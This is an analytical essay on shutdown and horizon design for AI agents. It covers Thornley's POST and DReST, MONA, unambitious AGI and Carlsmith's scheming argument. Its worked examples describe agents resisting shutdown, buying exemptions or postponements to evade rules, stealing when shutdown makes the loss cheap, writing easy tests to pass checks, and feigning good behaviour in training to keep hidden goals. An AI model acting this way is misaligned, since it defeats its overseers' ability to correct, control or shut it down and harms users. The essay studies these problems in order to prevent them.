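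Even a correct timer limits only one run of the agent. Suppose the operator starts a new copy every morning, and each copy can give up 1 today to set up a trade that earns tomorrow's copy 5. A copy that counts only today's earnings should refuse, since tomorrow's copy can't repay it. But a series of copies that all set up the trade earns 4 more per day than a series that never does. If the operator keeps the design whose series earns the most, they will tend to select agents that work for their successors, even though each agent shuts down on time.

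## Keeping an agent from acting against a date it foresees

An agent that foresees a rule can prepare for it, but it can also try to prevent it, postpone it or pre-empt it by doing now what the rule will soon forbid. The same calculation produces all of these responses. The agent with twenty contracts closes one on day 40 to avoid a charge of 100 on day 60. If someone offered it an exemption, it would have a reason to buy that instead.

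### When the reason to interfere appears

A shorter window delays the agent's reason to interfere but can make it much stronger. Suppose the agent can buy a permanent exemption that applies immediately. With k = 20 and no stale value, the exemption is worth nothing on day 39 and 230 on day 40, which equals the earnings the agent would lose within its window by closing all its contracts in time. With k = 5, the exemption is worth nothing until day 55 and then 1,520, because by that day the agent can no longer comply and would pay 1,500 in charges on day 60 and lose 20 in earnings.

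A short window does prevent slow forms of interference. If the exemption takes ten days to arrange, the agent with k = 5 never applies for it, because the benefit always lies outside its window. The agent with k = 20 could apply on day 40 and have it by day 50.

Postponement is particularly attractive to a short-sighted agent. Suppose the regulator sells one-day postponements for 300 each and accepts requests up to five days before the rule starts. The agent with k = 20 closes its contracts, because that costs 230, less than one postponement. On day 55, the agent with k = 5 can move the whole cost out of its window by delaying the rule to day 61, so it values a one-day delay as much as an exemption. It pays 300, and does the same on day 56. After 40 postponements it has spent 12,000, as much as its violations would have cost, and it still has 20 contracts.

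The terminal value function, V, also affects how strong the reason is. Suppose a machine with k = 5 earns 1 per step, and its operator plans to switch it off at step 100. The machine first sees the date at step 95. By being off at step 100, it would lose only 1 if V gives no value to running after the window, but 2,001 if V is 2,000, as in the timer example.

V can even give an agent a reason to interfere before the date enters the window. Suppose that machines with a backup generator have run longer in the past because they survived power cuts, so V scores a machine with a generator 50 points higher. The machine will then buy a generator for 40 at step 10. The shutdown date does not affect this decision, but the machine will keep running when an operator cuts the mains power at step 100. Comparing this machine with one that has no information about the date would not reveal the problem,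 because both would buy the generator.

A theorem by Thornley covers the general case, in which an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about what it does to the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies reject this assumption, and he compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running only as long as nobody asks it to stop, but it would then also need a reason not to prevent people from asking.

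### Short horizons as a safeguard

An agent that gives no weight to anything after a certain point has no reason to act against a later date. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) build on this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent works in episodes, inside a sealed room with a human operator, and maximises only the rewards the operator gives it in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it counts, so it has no use for power over that world.

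The proof depends on the agent learning that its rewards work this way. The agent is built to favour models of the world that use little memory, and the proof assumes that a model in which rewards depend on outside events needs more memory. The guarantee applies only after enough learning, and it does not cover what the operator does with the agent's advice after leaving the room. The agent also has no more reason to prepare for a later rule than to oppose it.

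*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep some of the preparation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward reinforces all the earlier actions that led to it. MONA reinforces each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

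In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for code, then wrote the code, and earned a reward if the code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the later reward for passing could not reinforce writing easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues found similar benefits in a task about loan applications and in a simple grid world that required longer plans.

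For the twenty contracts, this method could separate preparation from prevention. An agent with k = 0 loses only that day's earnings of 1 when it closes a contract, so an approval worth 2 for each closure from day 40 would make it comply on time. An exemption would earn it nothing on the day it bought one, so it would buy one only if the overseer approved. However, the agent's preparation would be only as good as the overseer's foresight. The agent could also still exploit, in a single step, a mistake in the overseer's judgement.

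Both designs limit the rewards in training, but the trained system may still care about what happens later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this a *beyond-episode goal*. Training puts direct pressure on a system's results within an episode, but many goals have no built-in time limit. As with the shutdown timer, good behaviour in training does not rule out such a goal. A system that values open contracts for their own sake could do well in every 50-day run and still oppose a rule that starts on day 60.

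Carlsmith also considers the reply that training would remove such a goal whenever it led the system to give up reward now for something later. A designer could deliberately create such situations. This works best before the system understands that it is in training, because afterward it could earn high rewards in order to keep its goal. A short episode therefore gives some protection against interference, but the designer has to test the trained system with dates beyond the episode to find out how much.

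### Risk-taking near the end

A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, so a reward R changes its total by

$$\tilde R=\max(-b,\,R)$$

An agent with a budget of 10 can therefore lose at most 10, however much damage it does. Its principal, the person or firm it acts for, bears the rest of the loss.

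Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The table compares the average rewards of the assistant's three options.

| Response | Probabilities | Full average | Average with b = 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
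| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer would serve the user best, but the assistant gives the very detailed one. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to reward a different outcome. Here, raising the reward for a neutral user above 9 would make the assistant ask for more detail. A larger reward for satisfied users would not help, because the very detailed answer produces more of them than the moderate one does.

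With many rounds left, an assistant with a low budget has the opposite fault and asks for more detail again and again, because losing the user would end its future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, in general, agents with a low budget take risks when few steps remain and protect their survival when many remain. Agents with a large enough budget do neither. A short horizon is therefore dangerous only when combined with a limit on losses, but an operator creates this combination by giving a failing agent an early shutdown date.

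They also gave five language models a gambling problem. A player starts with $1 and in each round can either take $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10, and has to stop when the money runs out. With three rounds, flipping first gives an average final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. With ten rounds, taking the dollar is better. All three reasoning models flipped the coin in the three-round game and took the dollar in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they took the dollar in the three-round game too. The two models without extended reasoning always took the dollar.

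The researchers present this as an illustration, not statistical evidence. The models' reasons were also inconsistent. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro capped its possible losses at the money it had, but in the ten-round game it counted the full $10, so its choice did not change purely because of the longer horizon.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes leaving the agent's horizon long and removing its preference about when it shuts down. A *trajectory* is a complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, hence the name POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always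 chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between a short run and a long run, even after either one is improved. Exact indifference is not enough, because an agent that is indifferent between earning $5 in a short run and $8 in a long one will prefer the long run if it pays $9. He compares the lack of preference he wants to that of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. The agent's lack of preference, unlike this person's, has to survive improvements of any size.

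A real agent can rarely choose how long it runs, but it can often change the probabilities of different run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as a customer with no preference between flavours would not bribe the seller to rig a random choice. An agent that satisfies POST would then have *neutrality*, meaning that it never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow its shutdown at step 2 or give up one paperclip to make that shutdown less likely.

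| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown at step 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time and allows shutdown, because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. The argument holds even though nobody wanted the agent to make paperclips.

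Often one option is better for an early shutdown and the other for a late one. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses X over Y if

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)>\sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

Here $X_l$ is what option X leads to if the run has length l, and $u_l$ measures how good that is. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. The neutral agent leaves the probabilities out, so it behaves as if it could not affect them. It can still invest, preferring an action that earns $3 at step 2 to one that earns $1 at step 1, because their totals summed over the two possible lengths are 3 and 2, respectively.

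### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Thornley's training method pays an agent less for repeating the same length. The agent plays a series of short games but cannot tell which game in the series it is playing. For collecting a coin of value c, it receives

$$\lambda^{\,n-N/L}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where N is the number of games already played in the series, n is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, L is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a game of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. This reward is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". Suppose that λ = 0.9 and that eight of the first ten games were short and two were long. The multiplier is then 0.73 for another short game and 1.37 for a long one. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier games, it does best by choosing each length at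 random with equal probability and collecting as much as possible in either case.

Thornley and his coauthors tested the method on small grids, where an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short game and one worth 3 in a long game. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 games. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin they could reach in either case. Eight other grids gave similar results, and the DReST agents did not need many more games than the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

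The researchers conclude that making an agent neutral reduced its usefulness only slightly. But they measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a game of the length it chose. In the example, the DReST agents collected about 2.5 coins per game and the ordinary ones about 3. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

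These experiments also do not test the most important step, which is getting from an agent that presses a delay button half the time to one that never resists shutdown. Thornley argues that agents in the real world always choose between probabilities. Each shutdown time remains possible whatever they do, so neutrality applies and the agent allows shutdown every time. This is plausible for a competent agent, but the grid agents could choose with certainty how long they ran, so the experiments do not show that training on such choices produces neutrality.

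### Objections to neutrality

The proof that a neutral agent never resists shutdown requires that resisting always hinders the agent's goals at least slightly. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since it takes time and energy the agent could have used to pursue them. He acknowledges exceptions, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient, so he recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way to build a helper is to make an exact copy, which would also be neutral.

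The problem is harder when still running would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resisted shutdown and was still running at step 3 would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now worse than allowing shutdown if shutdown comes at step 2 but better if it comes at step 3, so neutrality alone does not settle the choice. Neutrality+ wrongly favors resisting, which scores 0 + 10 with equal weights, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley's best reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no resources into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

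Neutral agents can also make plans that depend on news they have not yet received. An agent might build a robot that will delay its shutdown only if staying on proves profitable. This would make long runs more profitable on average, and a neutral agent considers only the average. In Thornley's example, the robot raises the average for a long run from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves it at 2 for a short run. If the robot costs $1, the agent does not build it. If the agent gives long and short runs equal weight, any cost above about $0.42 would deter it, since it would pay that cost in both cases. The operator can therefore discourage such plans by making them expensive, but has to know roughly how much the agent could gain.

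Neutrality also makes an agent careless about being shut down early. Suppose it can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2, and stealing will almost certainly get it shut down. If it stays on, it will earn another $100. Working legally is worth $100 to the user on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing brings $1 more whether it is shut down early or stays on. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. This works for mistakes that someone notices and can undo. As with the AI assistant, the user bears any remaining loss.

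A neutral agent can still take care to avoid accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not shut down in this sense. In his example, the shutdown signal is due at the same time whether the robot crosses a busy road or waits. Crossing scores 2 on average and waiting scores 3, so the robot waits.

### Whether a neutral agent winds down in good order

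An operator usually wants an agent not only to allow shutdown but also to finish or hand over its work first. A neutral agent has a reason to do this only if its preferences between runs of equal length take into account the state it leaves behind, and not just the reward it receives before shutdown.

Even an agent that takes into account the state it leaves behind may ignore an announced date. Suppose the operator announces a shutdown at step 100, and the agent thinks this date is 99% likely and divides the remaining 1% among nine later dates. Winding down before step 100 loses 10 in output and saves the user 50, but only if the shutdown happens at step 100. On average, winding down gains 39.5. But an agent that follows neutrality+ with equal weights adds a gain of 40 for step 100 to nine losses of 10, gets −50, and keeps working. It would make the same choice if step 100 were only 1% likely.

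The weights need not be equal. Thornley notes that the designer can scale the values for different lengths so that the agent acts as if some lengths were more likely than others. In this example, the agent would wind down if the designer gave step 100 more than 2.25 times the weight of each later date. But the designer sets the weights in training, possibly before the operator has chosen the date. If the weights followed the announced date, the agent could raise its total by getting the operator to announce a different one, so it would again have a reason to interfere.

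The agent still has a reason to make preparations that help no matter when it shuts down. If writing instructions for its successor lowers the agent's utility by 2 but saves it 20 at any date, it gains 18 at every possible length, so even a neutral agent with unsuitable weights will write them. For work that has to wait until the end, the operator could send the shutdown signal ten steps before cutting the power and train the agent to use those steps to hand over its tasks, so it would not need to anticipate the date.

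POST removes only preferences about the agent's own lifetime, so a neutral agent would still have a reason to buy an exemption from the charge on contracts. Thornley mentions other researchers' suggestion that the same method could remove preferences between other kinds of future. For example, a designer might train the agent to have no preference between futures in which the charge applies to it and futures in which it does not. The agent would not pay for an exemption, but it would also not close its contracts any sooner when the charge went from unlikely to almost certain.
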